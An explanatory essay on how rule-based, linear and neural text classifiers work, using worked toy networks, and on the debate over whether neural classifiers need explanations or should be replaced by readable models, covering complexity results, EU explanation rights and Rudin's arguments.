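# Why neural text classifiers cannot be read off from their computations, and whether they need explaining

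## How rules, word weights and neural networks classify text

A text classifier is a program that assigns one of a fixed set of labels to a text. A spam filter, for example, labels each email "spam" or "not spam". Other classifiers sort product reviews into positive and negative, file news stories by topic, or identify the language of a web page. Until the late 1980s, most working systems used rules that people wrote by hand. Later systems learned a weight for each word from examples, and many current ones are neural networks, which compute the label through layers of arithmetic on numbers set during training. A person can read a short list of rules and know how it will label the next text. They can also inspect the numbers in a neural network, but they can't tell from those alone what the next label will be or why. Researchers disagree about whether this calls for explanations, simpler classifiers,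 better tools or nothing.

Sebastiani's 2001 survey, *Machine Learning in Automated Text Categorization*, defines the task with two functions. The target function gives the right answer, true or false, for every pairing of a document with a category, but nobody has a formula for it. The classifier is a function that somebody builds so that its answers "coincide as much as possible" with the target's. The right answer is not always clear. Sebastiani gives the example of a news story about Clinton attending Dizzy Gillespie's funeral, which an expert could file under politics, jazz, both or neither. Experts disagree about such cases fairly often, so in practice the "correct" label is the one that a human annotator gave.

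### Rules and trees

Four very short reviews can show how the main kinds of classifier work. "Good" is positive, "not good" is negative, "bad" is negative and "not bad" is positive. Let g be 1 if the word "good" occurs in the text and 0 otherwise, and define b and n the same way for "bad" and "not". Each text is now three numbers. For example, "not bad" is g = 0, b = 1, n = 1. This representation loses a lot of information, including word order, but it is a normal way to prepare text for a simple classifier. It is usually called a "bag of words", or a "set of words" when, as here, the numbers record only whether each word occurs.

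A rule-based (or symbolic) classifier consists of explicit conditions on words or other named features. This rule list sorts all four texts correctly:

1. If the text contains "not" and "bad", label it positive.
2. Otherwise, if it contains "not", label it negative.
3. Otherwise, if it contains "good", label it positive.
4. Otherwise, label it negative.

"Not good" fails the condition in line 1 but meets the one in line 2, so it is classified as negative. A decision tree can hold the same logic as a series of branching questions. The first is whether the text contains "not". If it does, the next question is whether it contains "bad"; if it doesn't, the next is whether it contains "good". The list also classifies texts that nobody had in mind when writing it. A text with none of the three words reaches line 4 and is labelled "negative". Anyone who reads the list can find this default, though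 it may be a poor one.

Real rule lists were longer versions of this. The best-known example in Sebastiani's survey is Construe, a system that the Carnegie Group built for the Reuters news agency. A sample rule of the Construe type files a story under "wheat" if it contains any of these combinations: "wheat" with "farm", "wheat" with "commodity", "bushels" with "export", "wheat" with "tonnes", or "wheat" with "winter" but without "soft". Writing and maintaining such rules took a lot of work. A knowledge engineer had to extract them from an expert in the subject, the two had to revise them whenever the categories changed, and a new subject meant starting again. Jurafsky and Martin (2025) add in their standard textbook, *Speech and Language Processing*, that handwritten rules are fragile. Their example labels a text positive if "love" occurs without "don't" in front of it, and it is easy to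 think of sentences it would mislabel.

### Word weights

A linear classifier adds up one weight per word or phrase and compares the sum with a threshold. For the three words here its score is

score = w_g × g + w_b × b + w_n × n + c

where the w's are the weights and c is a constant. The label is positive if the score is above zero. A learning algorithm sets the weights from labelled examples, so nobody has to write rules, though somebody still has to decide which features get a weight.

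Jurafsky and Martin classify a film review using six features. The review has three words from a list of positive words (weight 2.5 each) and two from a list of negative words (−5 each). It contains "no" (−1.2), three first- or second-person pronouns (0.5 each) and no exclamation marks (which would have added 2). The logarithm of its length, 4.19, has a weight of 0.7. With a constant of 0.1, the sum, or score, is 0.833. Logistic regression, the most common linear classifier, converts this score into a probability with the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^−score), which gives a 70% probability that the review is positive. Each feature's contribution is visible in the sum, where the two negative words subtract 10 and the three positive words add 7.5.

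No classifier of this kind can sort the four short texts if its only features are single words. The proof takes four lines, one for each text:

- "good" is positive, so w_g + c is above zero.
- "not good" is negative, so w_g + w_n + c is zero or below.
- "bad" is negative, so w_b + c is zero or below.
- "not bad" is positive, so w_b + w_n + c is above zero.

Adding "not" to "good" changes the score only by w_n and must take it from above zero to zero or below, so w_n must be negative. Adding "not" to "bad" also changes the score only by w_n, but must raise it above zero, so w_n must be positive. More training data would not help, because no set of weights can meet both requirements.

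Adding features for pairs of words fixes this. Suppose "good" has a weight of 1, "bad" −1, "not good" −2 and "not bad" 2, while "not" alone has a weight of 0 and there is no constant. Then "good" and "not bad" each score 1, and "bad" and "not good" each score −1, as required. In practice, a program can create one such feature for each pair of neighbouring words in the training texts.

Pairs of words are not always enough, however. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert classified simple threshold units by their "order", the largest number of inputs that any one feature depends on. Single words give order 1 and pairs give order 2. According to the lecture notes *Minsky and Papert's Analysis*, their parity theorem shows that deciding whether an odd or even number of n inputs are switched on requires order n. Stacked negations have roughly this form, because each one flips the meaning of what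 it applies to. If ten different negating words could occur in a text and each flipped the label, a linear classifier would need at least one feature that depended on all ten.

### Two small neural networks

A neural classifier builds its own combinations of words. Its basic part is the unit, which multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds the results and a constant (the "bias"), and passes the sum through a nonlinear function. The output for a given text is the unit's activation. A very common nonlinear function is ReLU ("rectified linear unit"), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Without a nonlinear function, the network would be a linear classifier, because any number of layers of weighted sums reduces algebraically to a single weighted sum, as Jurafsky and Martin (2024) show in the neural network chapter of *Speech and Language Processing*.

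Network A has two units between its input and its score. Researchers call these "hidden" units.

h1 = ReLU(g − n)
h2 = ReLU(b + n − 1)
score = h1 + h2 − 0.5

As before, a score above zero means "positive". The unit h1 is active only when "good" occurs without "not", and h2 is active only when "bad" and "not" both occur. If either unit is active, the score is above zero.

Network B has the same shape and different weights:

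k1 = ReLU(b + n)
k2 = ReLU(b + n − 1)
score = 0.5 − k1 + 2 × k2

The table shows both networks' activations and scores, first for the four texts and then for the other four combinations of the three words.

| Words in the text | h1 | h2 | Score of A | k1 | k2 | Score of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| good | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| not, good | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | 1 | 0 | −0.5 |
| bad | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | 1 | 0 | −0.5 |
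| not, bad | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| none of the three | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| not | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | 1 | 0 | −0.5 |
| good, bad | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | −0.5 |
| not, good, bad | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |

Both networks label the four texts correctly, with identical scores, but they disagree on two of the eight possible inputs. A labels a text with none of the three words negative, while B labels it positive. A labels a text with "good" and "bad" but no "not" positive, while B labels it negative.

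The reason is that B does not use the word "good"; g does not appear in its formulas. Its score is 0.5 when "bad" and "not" are both present or both absent, and −0.5 when exactly one is present. That is enough to label the four texts correctly, because in those texts "good" occurs exactly when "bad" does not. Network A, by contrast, is the rule list above in another notation, and gives the same label as the list on all eight inputs.

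B is a slightly altered textbook example. Jurafsky and Martin use the same two hidden units to compute "exclusive or", the function that is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1, and B's score is 0.5 minus their output. Minsky and Papert proved that a single threshold unit cannot compute exclusive or. The slides *Limitations & Breakthroughs* derive this from four inequalities, much as in the proof about "not" above. Adding a hidden layer makes the function computable by changing how the inputs are represented. In B, "not good" and "bad" are different inputs but produce the same activations, k1 = 1 and k2 = 0. The final weighted sum then has to separate only three points instead of four, which a straight line can do.

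### Training

The weights in A and B are hand-picked to keep the arithmetic simple. In a working classifier, a training procedure finds them. It starts with small random weights and a set of labelled texts, then repeats the same steps many times. The network computes a score for a text, and the sigmoid turns the score into a probability. A loss function measures how far that probability is from the correct label. The usual loss function, cross-entropy, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network assigned to the correct label, so a probability of 0.7 gives a loss of 0.36 and a probability of 0.1 gives a loss of 2.30. An algorithm called gradient descent then changes each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the loss.

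That direction is straightforward to find for the last layer's weights but harder to find for earlier weights, which affect the loss only through later layers. The standard solution is backpropagation, which applies the chain rule of calculus from the output backwards. Jurafsky and Martin credit it to a 1986 paper by Rumelhart and colleagues.

One training step on network A illustrates this. For "not bad" the score is 0.5, which the sigmoid turns into a probability of 0.62. The correct value is 1, so the error at the output is 0.62 − 1 = −0.38. The sum inside h1 is −1 for this text, where ReLU is flat, so the weights into and out of h1 don't change. h2 is active, so the weights on the route through it do change. With a step size of 0.1, the weights from "bad" and "not" into h2 and the weight from h2 to the score all rise from 1 to about 1.04. The constants on that route also rise by about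 0.04. After this step, the score for "not bad" is slightly higher. A real training run adjusts millions of weights this way, usually on batches of texts, and the developers hold back some of the labelled texts (the test set) to check the result on examples not used in training.

This procedure does not favour A over B, because they give the four texts the same scores and therefore have the same loss. The loss of a neural network also has many low points, unlike that of logistic regression, which forms a single bowl. The random numbers a training run starts from partly determine which low point it reaches.

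### From eleven numbers to billions

Network A has eleven adjustable numbers, counting the weights that are zero. The networks people use to classify text have at least a few million times as many, and they do not start from three hand-picked words.

BERT, which Google researchers published in 2019, is the best-known example of an encoder, a network that turns a text into vectors (lists of numbers) for a later step to use. The masked language model chapter of *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives its dimensions. A program first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a vocabulary of 30,000. Each token gets a vector of 768 numbers from a learned table, plus another vector that encodes its position in the text, which preserves word order. The vectors then pass through 12 layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention computes how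 strongly each token matches every token in the text, turns each token's match scores into shares that add up to one, and mixes information from the tokens in those proportions. A block of ordinary units, similar to those in A and B, then processes the result. The vector for "good" in "not good" therefore differs from the vector for "good" on its own. The original model has about 100 million weights.

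Nobody could label enough reviews to set 100 million weights from scratch, so training has two stages. In pretraining, the procedure picks 15% of the tokens in ordinary text, replaces most of them with a blank marker, swaps some for random tokens and leaves a few unchanged. The network then predicts the original tokens. This requires no human labels. BERT's developers ran it on about 3.3 billion words, going over the data roughly 40 times.

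Fine-tuning then turns the encoder into a classifier. The developers place a marker at the start of every text and use the marker's final vector to represent the whole text. A small table of new weights converts that vector into one score per label. For three labels, the table has 768 × 3 = 2,304 weights. Training on labelled texts sets these weights and often adjusts the last few layers of the encoder.

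Researchers still commonly study classifiers of this type. In *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini (2026) examine one that sorts news articles into world, sports, business and science/technology. It computes a score for each category and picks the category with the highest score. For a text of the maximum length, 512 tokens, it produces 512 vectors of 768 numbers after each of its 12 layers. That is about 4.7 million activations for a single label, not counting the values computed inside the layers.

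The other common approach today is to prompt a large language model. The user writes an instruction that names the possible labels, followed by the text, and the model generates the label as the continuation. These models have learned to predict the next token of a text, which is itself a classification task with the whole vocabulary as its labels. They are much bigger than encoders. One version of Llama 3, which Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion weights, around 4,000 times as many as BERT.

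Zschache and Hartwig (2025), in *Comparing energy consumption and accuracy in text classification inference*, compared old and new methods on a real administrative task. During Germany's search for a nuclear waste site, members of the public submitted statements that officials had to sort by topic. The study covered 378 statements in 14 categories. The researchers used half of them to train logistic regression and a method that combines many decision trees, with word counts among the features. They also gave the task to language models with 7 to 72 billion weights, without training examples. The language models were no more accurate than the simpler methods.

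### Who writes the criteria

A person chooses every word and condition in a handwritten rule list. Algorithms can also learn rule lists and trees from labelled data, using the data to select conditions from features that a person has named.

In a linear classifier, a person chooses which features count, such as single words, word pairs or exclamation marks, and the data determine how much each one counts. Sebastiani thought this a good approach because picking out examples of a concept is easier than describing it in words. For example, most people can tell a complaint from a compliment, but writing down a procedure for doing so is much harder.

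A neural classifier also learns its features from the data. People still choose the number of layers, the labels and the training texts, but nobody decides what h1 or k1 will respond to. Saha, Majumdar and Mitra (2022), in *Explainability of Text Processing and Retrieval Methods*, see this as the main break with earlier practice. Older systems used features that people had chosen on linguistic grounds and could understand, such as words, phrases, counts and grammatical relations. Newer systems convert the text early on to vectors whose individual numbers have no obvious meaning.

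A user can also classify text by giving a language model a written instruction, such as "label the review positive if the customer would buy the product again." The instruction reads like a rule, but its effect on the label depends on billions of weights learned in training, whereas a rule list applies its conditions literally.

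## The view that networks cannot be read off and so must be explained

One view is that neural classifiers need explanations because a person who inspects their computations will not find the reasons for their behaviour there. Schlegel, Mendez-Guzman and Batista-Navarro (2022), in *Towards Human-Centred Explainability Benchmarks For Text Classification*, distinguish the "how", which is the computation a classifier performs, from the "what", which is its behaviour, and the "why", which is the explanation of that behaviour. A person can learn the what and the why of a decision tree, or another classifier made of symbolic rules, by looking at the how. They argue that looking at the how of a neural network does not directly reveal the other two. They make this claim in one sentence of a short position paper, and their only ground for it is that the training data largely determine what a network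 does. The claim needs more support than that, and parts of it are easy to misread.

### The what, the how and the why

Anyone who has a network's weights can predict its label for a text by running it, but only one text at a time. People who rely on a classifier usually care about its behaviour over a whole class of texts, such as all complaints written in dialect or all emails with a link to a bank, and nobody can run the network on every member of such a class. A one-line rule can cover a whole class. For example, the rule list for the four short reviews labels as negative every text that contains "not" but doesn't contain "bad", and a reader can see this without running anything.

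How a network classifies a text can be recorded as arithmetic. For "not bad", network A's record is h1 = 0, h2 = 1 and a score of 0.5, which means positive. This record is complete, and all of it can be inspected.

For the rule list, a record like this would also explain why the text is labelled positive, because it would show that the text contains "not" and "bad", as line 1 requires. The record for network A ends with h2 being 1, which explains the label only to someone who has already worked out that h2 responds to "bad" and "not" together. "Why" is also ambiguous, since someone may want to know which words produced the label or how training made the classifier depend on those words.

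The word "directly" matters in Schlegel and colleagues' claim because the weights fix every label the network will ever give. The digits of a 600-digit number likewise fix its prime factors, but reading the digits doesn't reveal the factors. The question is how much work it takes to get from the weights to the labels.

### Where the opacity comes from

A network's units come without assigned meanings. Demichelis (2024), in *What Is It That You Don't Understand?*, contrasts them with the symbols of older AI programs, such as "red" or "dog", which already meant something to the people who used them. If neuron 456 of a network produces the number 0.42, he writes, nobody can tell what that number stands for. The size of an activation can be interpreted only in relation to the rest of the network. If the weights into h1 in network A are multiplied by ten and the weight out of it is divided by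 ten, every score stays the same, but h1 is 10 for the text "good" instead of 1. Trying all eight inputs made it easy to give h1 and h2 meanings afterwards. In a large network, individual units may not even have a single meaning to find, if such networks spread each concept over many units, as the superposition hypothesis holds.

A word's effect also depends on the other words in the text. In a linear classifier with single-word features, "not" adds the same amount to the score of every text. In network A, adding "not" lowers the score of "good" by 1 and raises the score of "bad" by 1. It doesn't change the score of a text that contains neither word or both, although with both, h1 switches off and h2 switches on. The effect of "not" in network A must therefore be given separately for each of these four contexts. In a vocabulary of m words, each word has 2^(m−1) contexts, even if word order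 is ignored.

A decision tree also lets one word's effect depend on others, but it gives each combination a separate branch, whereas a network can encode the combinations in shared weights. In the earlier case of ten negating words, each of which flips the label, a tree needs 1,024 end points, one for every combination, but a network can manage with ten hidden units. This compactness accounts for much of the appeal of networks and much of the difficulty of reading them.

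Schlegel and colleagues base this view on the generality of networks. The same algorithm can learn to classify texts or to detect cats in pictures, depending on its training data. Someone who read the program for an untrained network would learn how many layers it has, but not whether it will sort reviews or news. Reading the training data wouldn't be enough either, because people cannot locate its influence within the trained network. For example, no weight is labelled "snow" in the image classifier Demichelis recalls, which came to treat snow as a sign of a wolf because all the wolves in its training pictures stood in snow.

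The remaining reason for this view is the size of the networks. The BERT news classifier described earlier produces about 4.7 million activations for one full-length article. A person looking at one per second without sleeping would need 54 days to see them all, and more than three years to see the model's 100 million weights. Size alone does not distinguish neural networks, because a linear classifier with a weight for each of 50,000 words and a tree with a million branches are also too big to take in as a whole. But a reader can understand one weight or one branch without the rest, which is rarely possible for a unit deep inside a network.

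### Opacity in the training process

Even a person who knew exactly which words a network responds to might not know how it came to do so. In *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, Stein and Raidl (2026) distinguish "prediction opacity", where people do not know which real-world patterns a trained network encodes, from "learning opacity", where they do not understand how its weights developed during training. Better access would not remove learning opacity. Developers already have the source code, settings, data and update rule, which together describe the training process completely, but they still cannot predict how a run will go.

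Stein and Raidl trace this to three properties that neural network training shares with complex systems such as the weather. One is that training is sensitive to the random starting weights. Even a seemingly minor change to the probability distribution that developers draw these weights from can have large effects. In one experiment they cite, a network learned its task with one distribution and failed to learn it with another. In a different experiment, the choice of distribution changed the test error by up to 12%.

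Training also involves feedback, because each weight's update depends on the other weights and then affects their next updates. In the training step on network A, the change to the weights into h2 depended on the weight out of it, and vice versa. The outcome is also sensitive to the training data. For example, adding one labelled text with none of the three words would be enough to make training favour either network A or network B.

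Stein and Raidl conclude that some of this opacity may be irreducible, since a procedure without these properties would no longer be the way neural networks learn. That seems right for the training history, but it matters less for individual labels. A person who disputes a label usually doesn't need to know how the weights developed, though a developer who wants to prevent the same mistake in the next version may. The experiments on starting weights also concern whether a network learns and how well, so we can infer little from them about which words it ends up relying on.

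### Measuring the work of finding a reason

For a long time, people commonly believed, without proof, that networks are harder to explain than trees or linear classifiers. In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) made this belief precise enough to prove. They count one class of classifiers as more interpretable than another if a computer needs less work to answer questions about its individual labels. In their setting, every input is a list of yes-or-no features, like the three words in the small networks, and there are two labels. They study three main questions, which network A's label for "not bad" can illustrate.

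- Minimum change: how few features must someone flip to change the label? The answer here is one. Removing "bad" leaves "not", which network A labels negative. Removing "not" also works, while adding "good" changes nothing.
- Minimum sufficient reason: what is the smallest set of features that guarantees the label at their present values, whatever the other features are? The answer is the presence of "bad" and "not". With both in place the text is positive with or without "good". Neither is enough alone, because network A labels both "bad" and "not" negative.
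- Counting completions: if someone fixes some of the features, how many ways of filling in the others give a positive label? With "bad" present and the other two words left open, three of the four possible texts are positive.

These questions can distinguish classifiers that give the same output. Networks A and B both label the text "good" positive, with a score of 0.5. In A, the smallest sufficient reason is that "good" is present and "not" is absent. In B, it is that "bad" and "not" are absent, whether or not "good" is present. Someone given only the label and score could not detect this difference.

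With a three-word vocabulary, all this takes a minute. To confirm that "bad" and "not" are sufficient, one has to check two texts, one with "good" and one without. With m words in the vocabulary, there are 2^(m−2) texts to check. For 22 words this is about a million. For 62 words it is more than a billion billion, which would take over 36,000 years at a million texts per second. BERT's vocabulary is far larger, at 30,000 tokens. Finding the smallest sufficient reason from scratch takes even longer, because every candidate set has to be checked separately. Trying every set takes 3^m text checks, which is 27 for three words and about 3.5 billion for 20.

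Some classifiers allow shortcuts. In a linear classifier, each word contributes a fixed amount. A program can therefore rank the words by how strongly they support the current label and flip the strongest first until the label changes. The same ranking also gives the smallest sufficient reason. In a decision tree, a program can work backwards from the end points, noting at each branching the fewest flips that lead to the other label. The table lists the results that Barceló and colleagues proved or collected. Decision diagrams are decision trees whose branches may rejoin, perceptrons are linear classifiers, and multilayer perceptrons are ReLU networks like A and B.

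| Question | Decision diagrams | Perceptrons | Multilayer perceptrons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum change | polynomial time | polynomial time | NP-complete |
| Minimum sufficient reason | NP-complete | polynomial time | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Checking a given sufficient reason | polynomial time | polynomial time | coNP-complete |
| Counting completions | polynomial time | #P-complete | #P-complete |

"Polynomial time" means that the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the classifier's size, so a computer can usually manage it in practice. A proposed solution to an NP-complete problem is quick to check, but nobody knows a method that finds one quickly in every case. For coNP-complete problems, a proposed counterexample is quick to check, such as a text that has the supposedly sufficient words but still gets the other label. Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems combine the two difficulties, because one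 has to find a set of features for which no counterexample exists. #P-complete problems require counting the solutions. Nearly all computer scientists believe that P ≠ NP, though nobody has proved it. If they are right, no polynomial-time method exists for any of these harder problems.

The problem is hard for networks because their units can compute logical operations. The unit h2 in network A, ReLU(b + n − 1), computes a logical "and" of two inputs, while ReLU(1 − x) computes "not x". With enough of these units, a network can reproduce any logical formula without being much bigger than the formula. Deciding whether the network ever gives a positive label then means deciding whether the formula has a solution, which is the best-known NP-complete problem. A fast method that worked for every network would therefore also work for every formula.

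Barceló and colleagues also show that, under certain conditions, deeper networks are harder to explain than shallow ones. For example, finding the minimum change is strictly easier for networks with 6 layers than for networks with 36. The proof requires a finer scale of difficulty, an extra unproved assumption about that scale, and a limit on how many digits each weight can have.

### How far the theorems reach

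These worst-case results rule out a fast method that works on every network, but they do not show that any particular trained network is hard to explain. The networks in the proofs encode logical puzzles, and a network trained on film reviews may be much more orderly. Barceló and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest looking for measures that track difficulty in practice. They also say that their definition is only a stand-in for human understanding. By their measure, a decision tree with ten million branches is easy to explain because a computer can answer questions about it in reasonable time, although no person could read it.

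The results treat every combination of words as a possible text. In network A, the presence of "bad" raises the share of positive texts from one in four to three in four. This is odd for a review classifier, and it happens because the count gives "not good bad" the same weight as "bad". Real texts are a tiny and very uneven sample of all combinations, so a set of words could guarantee a label in every text anyone will ever write but not in some nonsensical combination.

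The table also lists hard problems for simpler classifiers. Finding the smallest sufficient reason is NP-complete for ordinary decision trees. Counting completions is as hard for linear classifiers as for networks, although a program can efficiently approximate the count for a linear classifier but, on standard assumptions, not for a network.

Linear classifiers look worse when we ask about their general behaviour. In *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024) asked which features are sufficient for every input at once. They prove that every classifier has exactly one minimal set of such features, made up of those that affect the output for at least one input. This set contains all three words for network A but only "bad" and "not" for network B, which shows that B ignores "good".

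Finding this set takes polynomial time for a decision tree but is coNP-complete for a linear classifier, as it is for a network. The difficulty comes from words with small weights, which matter only if some combination of other words brings the score very close to the threshold. There may be no quick way to find out whether any combination does. Four of the five general questions that Bassan and colleagues examined are as hard to answer for linear classifiers as for networks. This counts against simply ranking linear classifiers as readable and networks as not. A person can read off why a linear classifier gave one text its label, but not necessarily what it will do over all texts.

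Combining readable classifiers can also make them hard to explain. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (Bassan, Amir and colleagues, 2025) studies ensembles, which are groups of classifiers that vote on the label. Many widely used ensembles consist of decision trees, like the one in the German study of nuclear waste statements. In general, ensembles of trees or of linear classifiers are as hard as neural networks on all four questions in the table. Two linear classifiers are enough to cause this, but a small number of trees still allows polynomial-time answers to several kinds of question. If this is the right measure of opacity, then opacity comes from how the parts of a classifier interact, and classifiers that aren't neural can be opaque too.

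The most recent results are more favourable to networks. Explanations guaranteed to hold for every input tend to be useless, because nearly every word matters for some input. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) therefore combines several earlier definitions into one that requires an explanation to hold only with a chosen probability. A set of words might, for example, have to preserve the label 95% of the time. The probability is measured on a fixed collection of texts instead of on all possible ones. With these changes, a program can find a minimal set of words for the classifier as a whole in polynomial time, for any classifier that runs in polynomial time, including a neural network. The program starts with all the words and repeatedly removes the one whose removal lowers the probability least, until removing any other word would bring it below the target.

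This works because fixing one more word never makes the label less certain on average over the inputs, though it can for a single text. Suppose all eight texts are equally likely, and take network A's positive label for "not bad" again. With no words fixed, half of the eight texts share that label. With "good" fixed as absent, as it is in "not bad", only a quarter of the remaining texts do. But averaged over all eight texts, fixing whether "good" is present raises the agreement from 50% to 62.5%. Because fixing a word can make a single text's label less certain, dropping words one at a time can stop at the wrong set. Bassan and colleagues prove that finding a minimal set for one label remains NP-hard for networks even on a fixed collection of texts.

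Describing what a classifier does is thus easier than Schlegel and colleagues' sentence suggests, as long as a summary of its behaviour on existing texts is enough. That summary is not guaranteed to hold for texts unlike those in the collection. Explaining why a classifier gave a particular text its label remains hard in general, and this is the explanation people want when a classifier has rejected their application or removed their post.

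### What the explanations are for

Schlegel and colleagues hold that because a classifier's computation doesn't show why it chose a label, each label needs an explanation. They grant that explanations would matter less if a classifier solved its task perfectly, but think that few text classifiers do. Their examples include systems that look for suicidal thoughts in social media posts, identify modern slavery, or flag misinformation, where a wrong label can do harm.

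An explanation can help a person decide whether to trust a label or challenge it. If a classifier flags a post as misinformation and the explanation makes no sense, that is a hint that the label is wrong. Developers can also inform users in other ways, such as by documenting how they built and tested the classifier, but Schlegel and colleagues prefer explanations because ordinary users can follow them without technical knowledge. Documentation also describes the classifier in general, rather than the particular label a user wants to contest.

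Explanations may also expose faults that accuracy does not reveal. A classifier can score well by relying on an accidental feature of the collected texts. If an explanation identifies that feature, a developer can see the problem before the classifier is used on texts without it. Schlegel and colleagues cite experiments in which people used explanations to notice such behaviour. All of this depends on the explanation being faithful, meaning that it reflects what the classifier computed, and how often explanations are faithful is a separate question.

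Schlegel and colleagues claim that learning to explain makes a classifier more reliable. They argue that explaining a label well is harder than giving it, so a system that explains well should also label reliably, though a system might understand a text and still explain it poorly. They cite four studies in which classifiers that learned to predict and explain together depended less on misleading patterns in the data. They propose adding explanations to benchmarks, the shared sets of test texts on which researchers compare classifiers. The people who label the texts would also mark the words that justify each label or write a short reason. Schlegel and colleagues expect this to take little extra effort, because choosing a label already involves having a reason for it.

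This argument has a gap, because a network could learn to produce the words a human would mark and, through largely separate weights, learn to produce the label from something else. It would then do well on both tasks, but its explanations would be plausible without being faithful. Schlegel and colleagues recognize part of this problem. They point out that comparing a system's explanations with human ones measures how convincing they are, not whether they influenced the label, but they still propose using such comparisons in the short term. In the longer term they want to measure how people respond to explanations, for example whether an explanation stops someone from sharing a false claim. This would test whether explanations are useful, but a useful explanation need not be faithful either.

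European Union law also gives a reason to explain classifiers. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) concerned a woman whom a mobile phone company had refused a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The court held that data protection law entitles people in her position to an explanation of how the system used their data to reach the result, even if the system is complex. A mathematical formula or a description of every step is not enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. It may be enough to say how far different data would have changed the result, which is close to the minimum change question. The right covers fully automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, so it could apply to a classifier that rejects job applications but is unlikely to cover a spam filter. Article 86 of the EU AI Act,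 *Right to explanation of individual decision-making*, adds a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the part that certain high-risk systems played in a decision. The Act's general application date of 2 August 2026 still stands, according to FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026). But Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) reports that an amendment has postponed Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III to 2 December 2027 for the types of system that Article 86 covers. Article 86 is in a later chapter and so appears to apply already, but the postponed sections include the rules for classifying a system as high-risk, so it is uncertain how much anyone can demand under the article before then.

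## The view that one should use a classifier people can read

A right to an explanation is of little use if the explanation can misdescribe the decision. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, pointed out in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) that European data protection law did not make clear whether an explanation had to be accurate, complete or faithful. For decisions that can seriously harm people, such as those about bail or medical treatment, she wants models that people can read directly rather than better explanations.

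### Explanations as second models

An explanation, in the sense Rudin criticises, is a simpler model built to imitate an opaque one. People could use a perfect imitation in place of the original, but an imperfect one is wrong about the original on some inputs. If an explanation agrees with a classifier on 90% of texts, it misdescribes the classifier on the other 10%, and someone who reads the explanation for a single text usually can't tell whether that text is among the 10%.

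Even perfect agreement would not make an explanation faithful. The rule list for the four short reviews agrees with network B on all four, so someone could offer it as an explanation of B. But the list classifies the review "good" by the presence of that word, which B ignores. Rudin's own example is COMPAS, software that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a linear model that included race to the COMPAS scores and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may use only other facts that correlate with race in the data, such as age and criminal history.

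An explanation can have even less to do with how the label was chosen. Kanatov, Bayan and Boranbayev (2026), in *Bug Severity Classification with Fine-Tuned Open LLMs*, describe a tool that labels software bug reports by severity. One language model picks the label. A second model is given the report and the label, told not to disagree, and asked to write a technical justification. The first model mislabeled about 47% of the test reports. Kanatov and colleagues expect the second model to justify wrong labels as readily as right ones, though they have not tested this.

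Rudin's argument works against explanations that stand in for the classifier, but a statement can be true of a classifier without being a copy of it. For example, "bad" and "not" together guarantee a positive label from network A. This is exactly true, although it doesn't describe what A does with most other texts. The argument doesn't work against sufficient reasons like this one, but finding them in a large network can take a lot of computation.

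Rudin also objects to explanations that are true but incomplete. In one of her examples, maps of the image regions that influenced a network's output looked nearly the same for the label "Siberian husky" as for "transverse flute". Highlighted words in a text have the same limitation, since they don't show what the classifier did with them. She also doubts that it is enough to tell people which change would have reversed a decision, though the EU's top court later accepted roughly this kind of explanation. A rejected borrower might qualify by cutting debt or by finding a better-paid job, and the system has no information about which is easier for that person.

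Rudin calls it a myth that readable models are less accurate than opaque ones, at least for data with meaningful features. Many people accept opaque models because of this belief. A rule list that an algorithm learned from Florida court data predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. It is about as accurate as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors.

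Rudin also gives a reason to expect such models to exist. Data are finite, so many different models usually fit them almost equally well. She calls these models the Rashomon set and argues that a large, varied set probably contains one that people can read. Networks A and B are a small example, because both label the four reviews correctly and A is the rule list in another notation. The bug reports suggest that real text tasks also have varied sets. A fine-tuned Llama 3 and a fine-tuned encoder had nearly the same accuracy on 2,000 reports, but exactly one of the two was right on 654 of them. This makes it more likely that a readable model of similar accuracy exists, but someone would still have to find it.

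### Readable classifiers for text

Rudin accepts that the choice of algorithm matters more for images and sound, where the raw inputs are pixels or sound samples. Text falls in between, because a word, unlike a pixel, means something on its own, but its effect still depends on the words around it.

One readable form is the scoring system, a linear classifier with few features and small whole-number weights, like the one with word pairs that sorted the four reviews. An algorithm that Rudin describes, RiskSLIM, searches for weights between −10 and 10 that minimise

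average loss + λ × (number of weights that are not zero)

The loss is the cross-entropy also used to train neural classifiers, and λ is the penalty for each added feature. CORELS, the algorithm that produced the Florida rule list, instead minimises the share of mislabelled training examples plus λ times the number of rules. If λ is 0.01, a rule must reduce training error by at least one percentage point to stay in the list.

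For text, penalizing the length of the list can lead the algorithm to delete rules for rare expressions. Suppose "not bad" occurs in one of every 200 training reviews. Deleting its rule would add half a percentage point of error but reduce the length penalty by a full point, so the algorithm would delete it. Languages have a great many such expressions, and a short list of rules cannot cover them all.

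A rule's length matters less if a reader needs only one line of it to understand a decision. Rudin recommends models made of alternative conditions, any one of which is enough to assign the label. The Construe rule for wheat has this form. If a story contains "bushels" and "export", that combination is enough to file it under "wheat", even if the rule has hundreds of others. Explaining why a story was not filed under "wheat" takes longer, because every combination must have failed. This form would suit a platform that has to justify removing posts but not leaving them up.

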